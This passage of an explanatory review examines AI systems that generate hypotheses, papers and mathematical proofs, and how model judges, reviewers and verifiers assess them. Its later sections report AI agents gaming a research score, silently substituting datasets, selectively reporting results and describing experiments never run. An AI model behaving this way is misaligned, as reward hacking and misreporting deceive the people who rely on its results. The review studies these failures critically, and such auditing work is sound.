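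| Liver fibrosis | Proposed three kinds of drug target | Set the question and ran the tests | Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Gene transfer in bacteria | Proposed and ranked explanations | Set the question and supplied background | The top-ranked explanation matched an unpublished finding |

In the leukaemia case, specialists read the highly ranked proposals and selected drugs from them. Binimetinib and pacritinib, two of the three drugs that worked, were already approved for other cancers. Another drug, KIRA6, which had less previous evidence for this disease, also inhibited leukaemia cells, at concentrations as low as 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive cell line. The success rate reflects both the tournament's ranking and the specialists' choices. The preprint gives no success rate for low-ranked drugs, or for drugs the same specialists might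 have picked without the system.

The *Nature* version also includes combinations of drugs that work better together than separately. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), an independent review, stresses that experts guided this work and decided which experiments to run first. It treats the results as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not as proof that the drugs would help patients. A trade report by Clinical Laboratory International similarly describes the ideas as plausible and testable, and says they hold up "at least in preliminary laboratory experiments".

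The liver study had something closer to a control, because Gary Peltz's group at Stanford, which ran the tests, also tried two targets that Peltz had picked himself. Drugs against those two didn't reduce the scarring, while drugs against two of the system's three targets did. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If two of the five targets were going to work no matter who had proposed them, both would be among the system's three 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, also questioned the novelty of the findings, telling *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

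The bacterial case is the best evidence for the ranking, because no scientist chose the top hypothesis. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA packs itself into a shell and attaches tails from various viruses, which lets it enter new hosts. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first.

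*New Scientist* pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described these elements stealing virus tails. The missing step was that the elements could also use tails from outside their own cell. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. Both points seem right. Combining scattered findings is useful, but it is easier when someone has asked the right question and supplied the most relevant paper.

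Google does not present the tournament as a substitute for experiments. Nature Asia reports that Google's team expects a scientist always to be in the loop, as do the developers of Robin, a drug-discovery system published on the same day. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Robin partly addresses this question, because one of its agents analyses laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments. The new measurements can overturn a ranking that more debate between models would only have reinforced.

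### Choosing between whole investigations

A hypothesis fits on a page, so Co-Scientist's judge can read two in full. A finished investigation is much longer. *Fully Automated Discovery of Phase Diagrams Using Agentic Large Language Models* (Amelung, Nägele and Marquardt, 2026) introduces Phasonaut, which takes about 64 steps to complete an investigation and produces code, plots and measurements along the way. Five investigations of this length are too much for one model to read at once.

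A phase diagram maps the states, or phases, a material takes under different conditions, such as the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. Phasonaut draws these diagrams for simulated magnets. It can set two parameters and take measurements, but it isn't given the equations behind the simulation. One agent works out which phases exist and how to tell them apart. A second agent then measures near the suspected boundaries and fits curves to them.

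Amelung and colleagues ran Phasonaut five times on each of eight systems and had models choose the best of the five runs. For each run, a fresh instance of GPT-5.2 read the complete transcript and final diagram and wrote a review. Another instance, the decider, then read all five reviews and chose a winner. Neither the reviewers nor the decider had the correct diagram. The decider chose five times, with the reviews in a different random order each time, and the most frequent choice won.

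For six of the eight systems, the decider picked the same run all five times, so the order of the reviews rarely mattered. The choices could still have been wrong, because all five decisions relied on the same reviews, including any mistakes in them.

Since the true diagrams were known, Amelung and colleagues could also check the accuracy of the chosen runs. They scored each diagram by how well its regions overlap with the true ones:

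$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|P_i \cap T_i|}{|P_i \cup T_i|}$$

Here $M$ is the number of true phases, $T_i$ is the true region of phase $i$, and $P_i$ is the predicted one. Every phase counts equally, whatever its size. If the true diagram has five phases and a run merges two equally large ones but gets everything else right, three phases score 1, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0, so the accuracy is 0.7.

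By this measure, having the reviewers and the decider pick a run generally worked better than relying on a single run. However, these were published systems, and Phasonaut's agents sometimes guessed which one they were looking at. The reviewers may also have recognised some of them, which would make their job easier than with a new material.

The method also can't choose anything better than the best run in the pool, a limit it shares with Elo ratings, so picking a winner can't fix an error that every run makes. On one quantum system, all five runs reported a central phase that doesn't exist. On one of the classical systems, none of the five separated two phases that should have been distinct.

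Merging results can work better than ranking them. With the newer GPT-5.4, a single phase-finding agent separated the two phases in three of five runs. When Amelung and colleagues ran three such agents side by side and told the boundary-mapping agent to keep every phase that proved robust, it separated them in all five. If each agent succeeds 60% of the time independently, at least one of three will succeed 94% of the time, and the next agent only has to recognise the better analysis. Co-Scientist's Evolution agent has a similar advantage over pure ranking when it combines two hypotheses.

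### What the decider misses

A review summarizes the transcript, so it can lose information that the reviewer didn't think worth mentioning, much as Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents can lose information. Phasonaut's agents, for example, tend to fixate on an early picture of the diagram and rarely abandon it entirely when new data contradict it. In the transcript, this might appear as an odd measurement followed by a confident explanation. If the reviewer accepts the explanation, it may leave out the measurement, and the decider has no way of knowing that the measurement existed.

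Reviewing each run separately can also leave useful evidence unexamined. Suppose one run splits a region into two phases and the other four don't. The measurements that would settle the question may be in all five transcripts, but the reviewers of the other four runs have no reason to look for them because they haven't seen the split. The decider is the first to notice the disagreement, but unlike the reviewers, it has no access to the data. It has to judge by how convincing each review sounds, so a generous reviewer can tip the choice, as can happen with absolute scores.

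Amelung and colleagues didn't compare their decider with one that could read the transcripts, so we don't know how much worse it does without them in practice. An easy improvement would be to let the decider go back to a transcript with a specific question. For a real unknown material, Amelung and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on any reader, in which the agent predicts from its diagram how the system will behave at new settings or at a larger size, and that behavior is then measured.

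## Systems that write and review whole papers

Phasonaut produces a phase diagram. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, goes further and produces a finished paper and a review of it. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) limit the system to machine learning, where experiments usually need only a computer.

### From idea to manuscript

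The AI Scientist first proposes ideas in a field the user names. It then searches the literature for each idea and discards those too close to published work. One version also rates its ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

In the more autonomous version, the experiments form a tree. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a script and runs it, and a vision model inspects the plots. If the script crashes or the plots are misleading, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it. GPT-4o chooses which working attempts to develop further, based on their results and the quality of their plots. The search has four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. After each stage, a model selects one attempt as the starting point for the next.

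The system then fills in a conference template section by section, searches for citations, and revises the draft after a vision model comments on the figures. Model judges select which results go into the paper at several points before anyone reviews it.

### The automated reviewer

The reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. Its prompt describes the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and includes the paper and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. The model returns strengths, weaknesses, questions, numerical scores and a decision to accept or reject. The system collects five independent reviews. In a final call, the model acts as the area chair, the person who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, and makes one decision from all five reviews. Lu and colleagues call this step a meta-review, but unlike Co-Scientist's meta-review,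 it is a verdict on the paper.

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes both acceptances and rejections. They used one set of papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, which was too recent to have been in its training data. The human comparison comes from NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees and checked how often the two agreed.

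| | Human committee | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accuracy of rejecting every paper | not given | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that rejected every paper would have been as accurate as the automated reviewer on the older set. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so rejecting everything scores 50%. By this measure, the automated reviewer does about as well as a human committee.

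But on the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's two error rates are those of the human committee, swapped. The automated reviewer accepted half of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human committee rejected half of those that the other committee accepted.

Leniency is a worse fault than harshness in a judge of mass-produced papers. Suppose a conference would accept one in ten of the papers a system writes. At the 2025 error rates, the reviewer would pass 83% of those and 52% of the rest, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good enough for the conference. At the human committee's error rates, 24% would be.

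Lu and colleagues also report that the reviewer scored higher than the human committee on F1, with 0.62 and 0.67 against 0.49. F1 combines the share of "accept" verdicts that are right with the share of acceptable papers that get accepted. Beating the committee is not much of an achievement, because random decisions scored almost as high as the committee, at 0.47 and 0.48 on the same papers. The comparison is also inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the two conferences received different papers.

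### Three papers under human review

Lu and colleagues also sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The team's own reviewers thought that one of the three was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

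At a 70% acceptance rate, three ordinary submissions would produce about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with average workshop papers or considerably worse ones.

People also chose which papers to submit. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea, but edited nothing. Lu and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have appeared without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. However, someone would still have had to pick them out from the others, and the acceptance rate of unfiltered papers is unknown. The automated reviewer couldn't have replaced these people entirely, because it reads only the paper and they also read the code.

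### Agent Laboratory and human guidance

In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a person chooses the idea. Agents with titles such as "PhD", "Postdoc" and "ML Engineer" then review the literature, plan and run the experiments, and write a report. One model judge scores each program from 0 to 1 by how well the code and its output match the plan. Another, adapted from an earlier version of the AI Scientist's reviewer, scores the drafts.

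The system wrote 15 papers without further human help, and ten PhD students each rated three of them. The students' average score was 3.8 out of 10, compared with 6.1 from the automated reviewer. Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 5.9, so the papers were on par with accepted work by the automated reviewer's scores but far below it by the students'.

The automated reviewer also reversed the human ranking of the models. Humans scored papers written with o1-preview highest (4.0), followed by o1-mini (3.8) and GPT-4o (3.5), while the automated reviewer's averages ranged from 5.9 to 6.2 in the opposite order. These differences are small and could be noise, but they matter for Lu and colleagues' finding that newer models write better papers, because all the scores behind it came from their automated reviewer. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. The trend is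 plausible, but human ratings of the same papers would be much stronger evidence for it.

In an earlier test on 500 conference submissions, the reviewer was almost as accurate as people (65% against 66%). One likely reason the results differ is that people wrote those submissions. Another likely reason is that Agent Laboratory revises its drafts using this reviewer's scores, which favours qualities the reviewer overrates. Training a generator against a judge favours such qualities much more strongly.

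In "co-pilot" mode, a person inspects the output of each stage and can send it back with notes. Outside raters gave the resulting papers 4.38 out of 10, 0.58 more than the autonomous papers. On four-point scales, quality rose by 0.75 and soundness by 0.48, but significance and contribution barely changed. Guidance apparently improved how well the agents carried out the research more than what they found.

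The evidence for this is limited. The average scores for each group of co-pilot papers are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests about four ratings per group. The researchers who guided the agents were also less impressed than the outside raters. They gave the experiments 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for autonomous papers from the same model, and said they had difficulty getting the agents to carry out their ideas.

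### Scoring a finding by how far it shifts belief

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores datasets without a research question. The system measures how much a finding changes a model's beliefs, instead of asking a judge whether the finding is good.

One agent proposes an experiment, another predicts its outcome as a hypothesis, and a third writes the code. An ordinary program runs the code and returns the output, so no model can invent the results at this step. An analyst agent interprets the output and can ask for corrected code, with six attempts allowed. A reviewer agent then checks whether the experiment followed the plan and can send it back for revision once.

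To score the finding, the system asks a model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. If the model answers "true" $k_{\text{prior}}$ times before and $k_{\text{post}}$ times after, its beliefs are

$$P_{\text{prior}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}},\; 1 + n - k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$P_{\text{post}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}} + k_{\text{post}},\; 1 + 2n - k_{\text{prior}} - k_{\text{post}})$$

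A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. The Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior belief from the prior, $D_{KL}(P_{\text{post}} \,\|\, P_{\text{prior}})$. A finding counts as surprising only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5.

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before seeing the results, which gives a mean of 25/32, or 0.78. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 30 afterwards, the mean falls to 28/62, or 0.45, and the finding counts. If it answers "true" 9 times, the mean is 34/62, or 0.55, and the finding doesn't count, even though most of the new answers reject the hypothesis. The second mean includes the earlier answers, so when the model starts out confident, only a strong result counts as surprising.

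The system then explores further around hypotheses that led to surprises. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with graduate degrees in technical fields to assess hypotheses from four datasets. About 67% of the findings chosen by Bayesian surprise also surprised these people, compared with 11% of those chosen by asking a model whether a finding was surprising. However, they rated the findings about equally interesting and useful whichever method had chosen them.

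A surprise can also come from a bug that reverses a result or from a fluke in the data, and either will shift the model's belief just as a real discovery would. On one dataset, two annotators from the team judged 98% of the implementations faithful. At that rate, about 10 of 500 experiments would be faulty. Those 10 would probably be overrepresented among the surprises, because a wrong result is more likely than a right one to contradict a well-informed expectation. Surprising findings therefore need an independent check more than the others do.

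### Steering by a measured score

Some systems score results automatically instead of asking a model for its opinion. AutoResearch lets an agent edit a single training script, runs the script for at most five minutes, and measures how well the resulting model predicts text held back from training. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) attribute the success of such systems to the narrow task, the quick test and the automatic score. They argue that research in general has none of these, and that the importance of a result may become clear only years later.

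Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applies the approach to a research problem. A weak model supplies the training examples for a stronger one, and the task is to get the stronger model to perform better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's result} - \text{teacher's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{teacher's result}}$$

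Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and reached a "performance gap recovered" (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings and code and could submit any method for scoring, reached 0.97 after a further five days. The copies used 800 hours of agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. They had far more working time than the two people, but the improvement is still very large.

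The agents did this without fixed roles. Anthropic found that prescribing a sequence of steps (propose ideas, plan, write code) badly hurt progress, while giving each agent a different starting point helped a lot. Otherwise, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. This is some evidence against dividing research into rigid stages, at least when agents can use a reliable score to see which ideas work.

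A measured score avoids several weaknesses of a model judge. Confident wording can't raise it, and a 0.97 today means the same as a 0.97 next week on the same test. It is less informative about whether a method will work elsewhere. The agents found their best method on chat tasks. When Anthropic tried it on two other kinds of task, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

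The agents also gamed the score. One bypassed the weak teacher by exploiting a regularity in the answers. Another obtained the correct answers by a direct test instead of having the model predict them. Both methods raised the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people must inspect the methods as well as the results. Measuring results leaves a judge with less to do, but someone still has to check that the method was legitimate.

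### What audits have found

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist for four kinds of bad practice. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

For one test, they corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would then suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system had done this, but four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100% because the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller or synthetic one. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. Its papers didn't mention the substitution, and neither did some of the AI Scientist's.

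Another test found selective reporting. Each system generates several candidate experiments, and a model judge picks which to pursue or report. The judge should choose using training and validation data and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave the judges five candidates, then the same five with the test results reversed, so that the candidate that did best in training now had the worst test results. An unbiased judge would have made the same choices both times. Agent Laboratory's judge picked the candidate that did best in training 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after. The AI Scientist's judge picked it 82% of the time before and 31.5% after, and after the reversal it picked the candidate that did worst in training 49% of the time.

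Reporting only the best of many results inflates performance even when the data is sound. Suppose 20 methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 examples. The best of the 20 will score about 72.7% by chance alone, and a paper that reports only that method will appear to have found an improvement.

The systems also chose benchmarks badly. Agent Laboratory took the first four of 20 listed benchmarks in 82% of cases, whatever their order. When the prompt included the best previous results, 47% of the benchmarks that the AI Scientist chose came from the easiest group, compared with 18% otherwise. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported only flattering metrics, though both chose metrics somewhat arbitrarily. Newer models may choose better than the old ones these systems used, but a better model doesn't fix the design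 flaw of showing test results to the judge that selects experiments.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined finished work from a different system, AutoSOTA, which tries to improve on published AI methods. Of its 188 projects, 96 included enough material to check. In 28 of those, the report and the code disagreed or the code contained a serious flaw. The most common problem, found in ten projects, was code that differed substantially from the method in the report. Seven projects leaked test data or labels into training or tuning, and one had results typed directly into the code.

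Eight projects had problems of this kind even though re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers. For example, one report credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different technique. The first draft of the wetland study had the same kind of problem.

### Errors that need code and logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. For each kind of bad practice, they gave the model Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They had inserted some of the flaws by hand.

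| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The auditor did little better than guessing when it saw only the paper. Leaked data is hard to detect this way because a paper can read the same whether or not its code mixes training and test data. The AI Scientist's reviewer also sees only the paper, so it probably detects such flaws just as poorly.

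A careful reader of the paper can still catch a fair number of problems. Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the AI Scientist's common faults, and a reader can find all of these by reading the paper or searching the literature. The reader can also see when the abstract overstates the paper's results. A reader who knew about the corrupted labels would have questioned a score of 100%.

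A reader can check the code to see whether the program uses the stated method and data. From the logs, a reader can learn how many experiments the system ran, which ones it left out of the paper, and whether the steps described in the paper happened. One Agent Laboratory paper described tuning and a training schedule that the system never carried out. The text was fluent and technically plausible, so a reader would have needed the code or logs to discover this.

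Automated audits with full access still raise many false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' test, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. When Shen and colleagues adapted that auditor to their 96 projects, it flagged 94 of them, including all 28 with problems. Their own system, ReAgent, compares each claim with the code and then runs the experiments. The first step flagged 39 projects, 23 of them correctly. It therefore classified about 78% of the projects correctly, compared with about 71% if every project had been called sound. ReAgent is useful for deciding which projects a person should examine, but it isn't accurate enough to replace that person.

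*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial that tests whether audit agents help people find errors planted in an agent-written paper. One group gets the paper and the code, while the other also gets records of the work and can consult audit agents. With eight participants, the trial can detect only a very large effect.

Many systems lack the public records that such audits require. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% have public code, but only 38% have public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. Without those records, a reviewer can check the method in the code but can't tell how many unsuccessful runs came before the one in the paper.

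## Proof-writing agents and their referees

A mathematical proof can be checked without code or logs, and the number of failed attempts behind it doesn't affect whether the argument works. A judge that reads only the finished text could therefore in principle catch every error, but one wrong step can go unnoticed in dozens of pages of otherwise sound mathematics.

The systems Aletheia, Rethlas, Danus and Pharos write proofs in ordinary mathematical English and check them with a model, while OSVerify only checks proofs. The main overview of Rethlas, Danus, Pharos and OSVerify is *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* by Shurui Liu, who helped develop all four and describes the account as biased. It is a good source on how the systems work, but its success stories call for more caution.

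### One generator and one verifier

Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator that writes a proof, a verifier that looks for errors and a reviser that repairs them, and the cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the proof. Aletheia runs on the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it also searches the web to check theorems and avoid inventing them.

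In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four open ones on its own. When correct proofs are this rare, false acceptances can easily outnumber them. If a verifier checked one wrong proof for each of the other 696 problems and accepted 5% of those proofs, it would return about 35 wrong proofs along with the four correct ones.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, which uses a similar loop with two agents. The generator writes a "blueprint", a list of lemmas with proofs that ends with the target theorem in its original wording. It can work out toy examples, look for counterexamples, split the problem into subgoals and query a search engine for published theorems. Rethlas turns off literature search every other round so the generator doesn't rely on it too heavily.

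The verifier goes through the blueprint step by step. If the proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, the verifier considers whether the assumption is unnecessary or the generator has left out part of the argument. It also looks up cited theorems to confirm that they exist and use terms in the same sense as the proof. It then returns lists of critical errors and gaps, with hints for repair. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the verifier reports no errors or gaps.

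The generator keeps its context from round to round, so it has a record of which approaches failed. The verifier starts each round with a fresh context and sees only the blueprint and its references. If it also saw the generator's reasoning, that reasoning might convince it too.

A fresh verifier also doesn't see earlier objections, so it may miss an unrepaired error that a previous verifier caught, as in SCALAR. If each new verifier independently has a 10% chance of missing the error, there is a 65% chance that at least one will miss it in ten rounds. The zero-errors rule is therefore less strict than it sounds, unless the generator makes good use of the feedback.

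One of Rethlas's successes contains a small slip of this kind. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas requires the generator to quote every outside theorem in full, but the key theorem was in a copyrighted book. The generator cited a survey instead, and the survey's version lacked the part that the proof needed. The result still holds, but the verifier is supposed to check citations.

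### A shared graph of accepted facts

A single blueprint becomes a problem when proofs get long, because the generator has to reread all of it in every round and several generators can't safely edit it at once. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the blueprint with a network of small results.

Danus runs three to nine Rethlas generators in parallel as workers. Each worker tries to prove one claim at a time, such as a lemma or a counterexample, and submits the proof to a fresh verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof, the claim becomes a "fact", and the system records which earlier facts the proof used. These records form a graph with an arrow from each fact to the facts whose proofs use it. Other workers can use a fact without reading its proof, which keeps their contexts short.

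A main agent plans the search and assigns the work, but does no mathematics itself. Danus enforces this division by controlling which tools each agent can call:

| | Main agent | Worker | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the shared notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit a claim | No | Yes | No |
| Decide whether a proof is correct | No | No | Yes |

These permissions prevent the main agent from adding a missing lemma to the graph, even when it is convinced that the proof is nearly finished. A written instruction to leave the mathematics to the workers would be easier to break. Plans, dead ends and advice from a stronger model go into the shared notes, which the system treats as suggestions rather than established results.

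### Five days on matroids

A matroid describes which subsets of a collection are independent, in a sense that generalizes the linear independence of vectors. A matroid that comes from actual vectors has an associated geometric space, whose tangent bundle describes the directions in which one can move at each point. The task was to define a counterpart of this bundle for every matroid, including those that don't come from vectors, and to prove three of its properties.

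Seven workers spent about five days on the problem, with around 50 hours of active work. They built a graph of 3,157 accepted facts, with dependency chains up to 54 facts long. The main theorem needed 499 of these facts according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, and 664 according to Liu and colleagues. On either count, about four-fifths of the facts were not used in the final proof. Many came from other approaches that the workers had pursued in parallel.

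GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on the same problem, and Rethlas failed in three runs. Rethlas and Danus used the same models as workers and verifiers, so Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organised them. This is probably part of the explanation, but Danus also consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, and a Rethlas run typically lasts only one to five hours. Without a comparison at equal compute, it is unclear how much the graph contributed.

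The choice of problem also favoured Danus over the model alone. The developers tried their own systems on it after a mathematician who had just solved it mentioned that GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't. The comparison therefore used a problem that GPT-5.5 Pro was already known to have failed.

Danus also declared the task finished too early. The problem asked for a construction with integer coefficients, but the paper gave one with rational coefficients. Human experts noticed, and Danus then solved the integer version. The main agent confirms that the target theorem has entered the graph, so the system can stop at the wrong theorem even if the verifier checks every proof correctly.

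### How one false acceptance spreads

Suppose the proof of fact B uses fact A, and the proof of fact C uses B. If the verifier wrongly accepts A, B and C are unsupported, although both follow correctly from the facts they cite. Later verifiers can look up A, but no worker has a reason to prove it again.

A long proof needs an extremely reliable verifier. If each accepted fact had a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 facts behind the matroid theorem were true would be below 1%. If each had a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all were true would be about 61%.

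These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because the verifier can also accept a bad proof of a true claim. Human checkers found such a case in the matroid paper, where the system had treated a lemma as proved without a valid argument. The lemma is true and has a short proof, so the main theorem still holds.

When someone finds a false fact, Danus can revoke it together with everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the example above, revoking A removes B and C but leaves D. This may remove too much, since C might have another proof that doesn't need B, but a worker can always prove C again.

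Danus had to revoke facts in only one of the six projects that Liu and colleagues describe, a project on a conjecture about singularities (points where a shape is not smooth). A published reference had given a wrong definition of "nilpotent", and the error had carried over into the argument. The verifier treats cited references as correct, so it didn't flag the error. Human experts found it in the finished paper. Danus then revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from the remaining 687 facts.

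Liu and colleagues say that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof. Their evidence is mainly that experts found few errors in the finished papers, which contain only a fraction of the accepted facts. In the singularities project, the main theorem depended on about ten of 687 facts. Liu and colleagues report no systematic check of the rest, so the false acceptance rate for the whole graph is unknown.

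Errors can also enter when the main agent writes up correct facts as a paper. When it compresses several proofs into one paragraph, it may skip a step or join two statements that don't quite fit together. Danus therefore sends the complete draft back through the verifier, which in one project rejected a draft that misstated a key lemma. Experts still have to check the result, which often takes a week or two for a proof that Danus found in a day or two.

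### Fewer, larger steps

Pharos is the successor to Danus, rebuilt for stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. It keeps the graph, the workers and the verifier, but drops the outside consultant. The main agent maintains a "route board", which lists possible strategies, their status and what to try next. Workers can run numerical experiments, and they spend one to two hours on a fact instead of about ten minutes.

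In one run of almost 20 hours, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a result that implies the Hartshorne conjecture, which other mathematicians had already proved by different means. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed on the same problem even after many rounds of guidance from experts. The final proof uses only four of the 273 facts the run produced.

A proof that relies on four facts instead of 499 has far fewer places where a false acceptance could invalidate it. If each of the four had a 5% chance of being false, all four would be true 81% of the time. A proof with 499 facts would need an error rate of about 0.04% per fact to match that. But longer arguments are harder to check, and no published error rates show which effect is larger.

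### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

Danus and Pharos put most of their extra computation into generating proofs, and the developers built OSVerify to put more into checking them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the cost to human reviewers. Their target is to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of correct ones, usually 5%. Suppose a share $p$ of all candidate proofs is correct, and a verifier rejects a share $r$ of the wrong ones and a share $q$ of the correct ones. The number of proofs an expert has to read for each correct one is then

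$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

If 5% of the candidate proofs are correct, an expert without a verifier reads 20 proofs for each correct one. A verifier that rejects 58% of the wrong proofs and 5% of the correct ones reduces that number to 9.4.

OSVerify divides the checking between two agents. An error proposer reads the whole proof and lists possible errors. The system then splits the proof into halves and quarters, and the proposer examines each piece separately with the full proof still in view. Checking up to seven pieces, including the whole proof, makes the proposer less likely to skim past a bad step.

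The proposer also raises many false alarms, so a validator checks each proposed error separately and decides whether it is not an error at all, a minor one, or one serious enough to invalidate the proof. The validator resembles a meta-judge, except that it assesses individual criticisms instead of choosing among complete judgments.

The system asks the validator about each proposed error 16 times, and the proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives:

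$$s(x,y) = \max_{e}\; P(\text{validator calls error } e \text{ substantial})$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y$ is the proof. If three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 votes out of 16, the score is 15/16, because one fatal error invalidates a proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold.

Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the validator with GRPO, on 1,687 proposed errors labelled as substantial or not. An untrained validator that could see a reference answer labelled the errors proposed for wrong proofs, and every error proposed for a correct proof counted as a false alarm. Another system, DeepSeekMath-V2, trains the verifier itself to report only real errors.

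### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All the methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

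Putnam100 uses problems from a university competition, Hard2Verify uses other difficult competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval uses lemmas from mathematicians' research. A single judge scores zero on two of the benchmarks because it rejects more than 5% of the correct proofs and can stay within that 5% limit only by accepting every proof.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. On Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of wrong proofs with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. As with Elo ratings, repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per proof on the same problems, voting rejected 41% of the wrong proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%.

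The numbers in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the results. The samples are also small. The 5% limit allows two false rejections among the 50 correct proofs in Putnam100, and only one in each of the other benchmarks.

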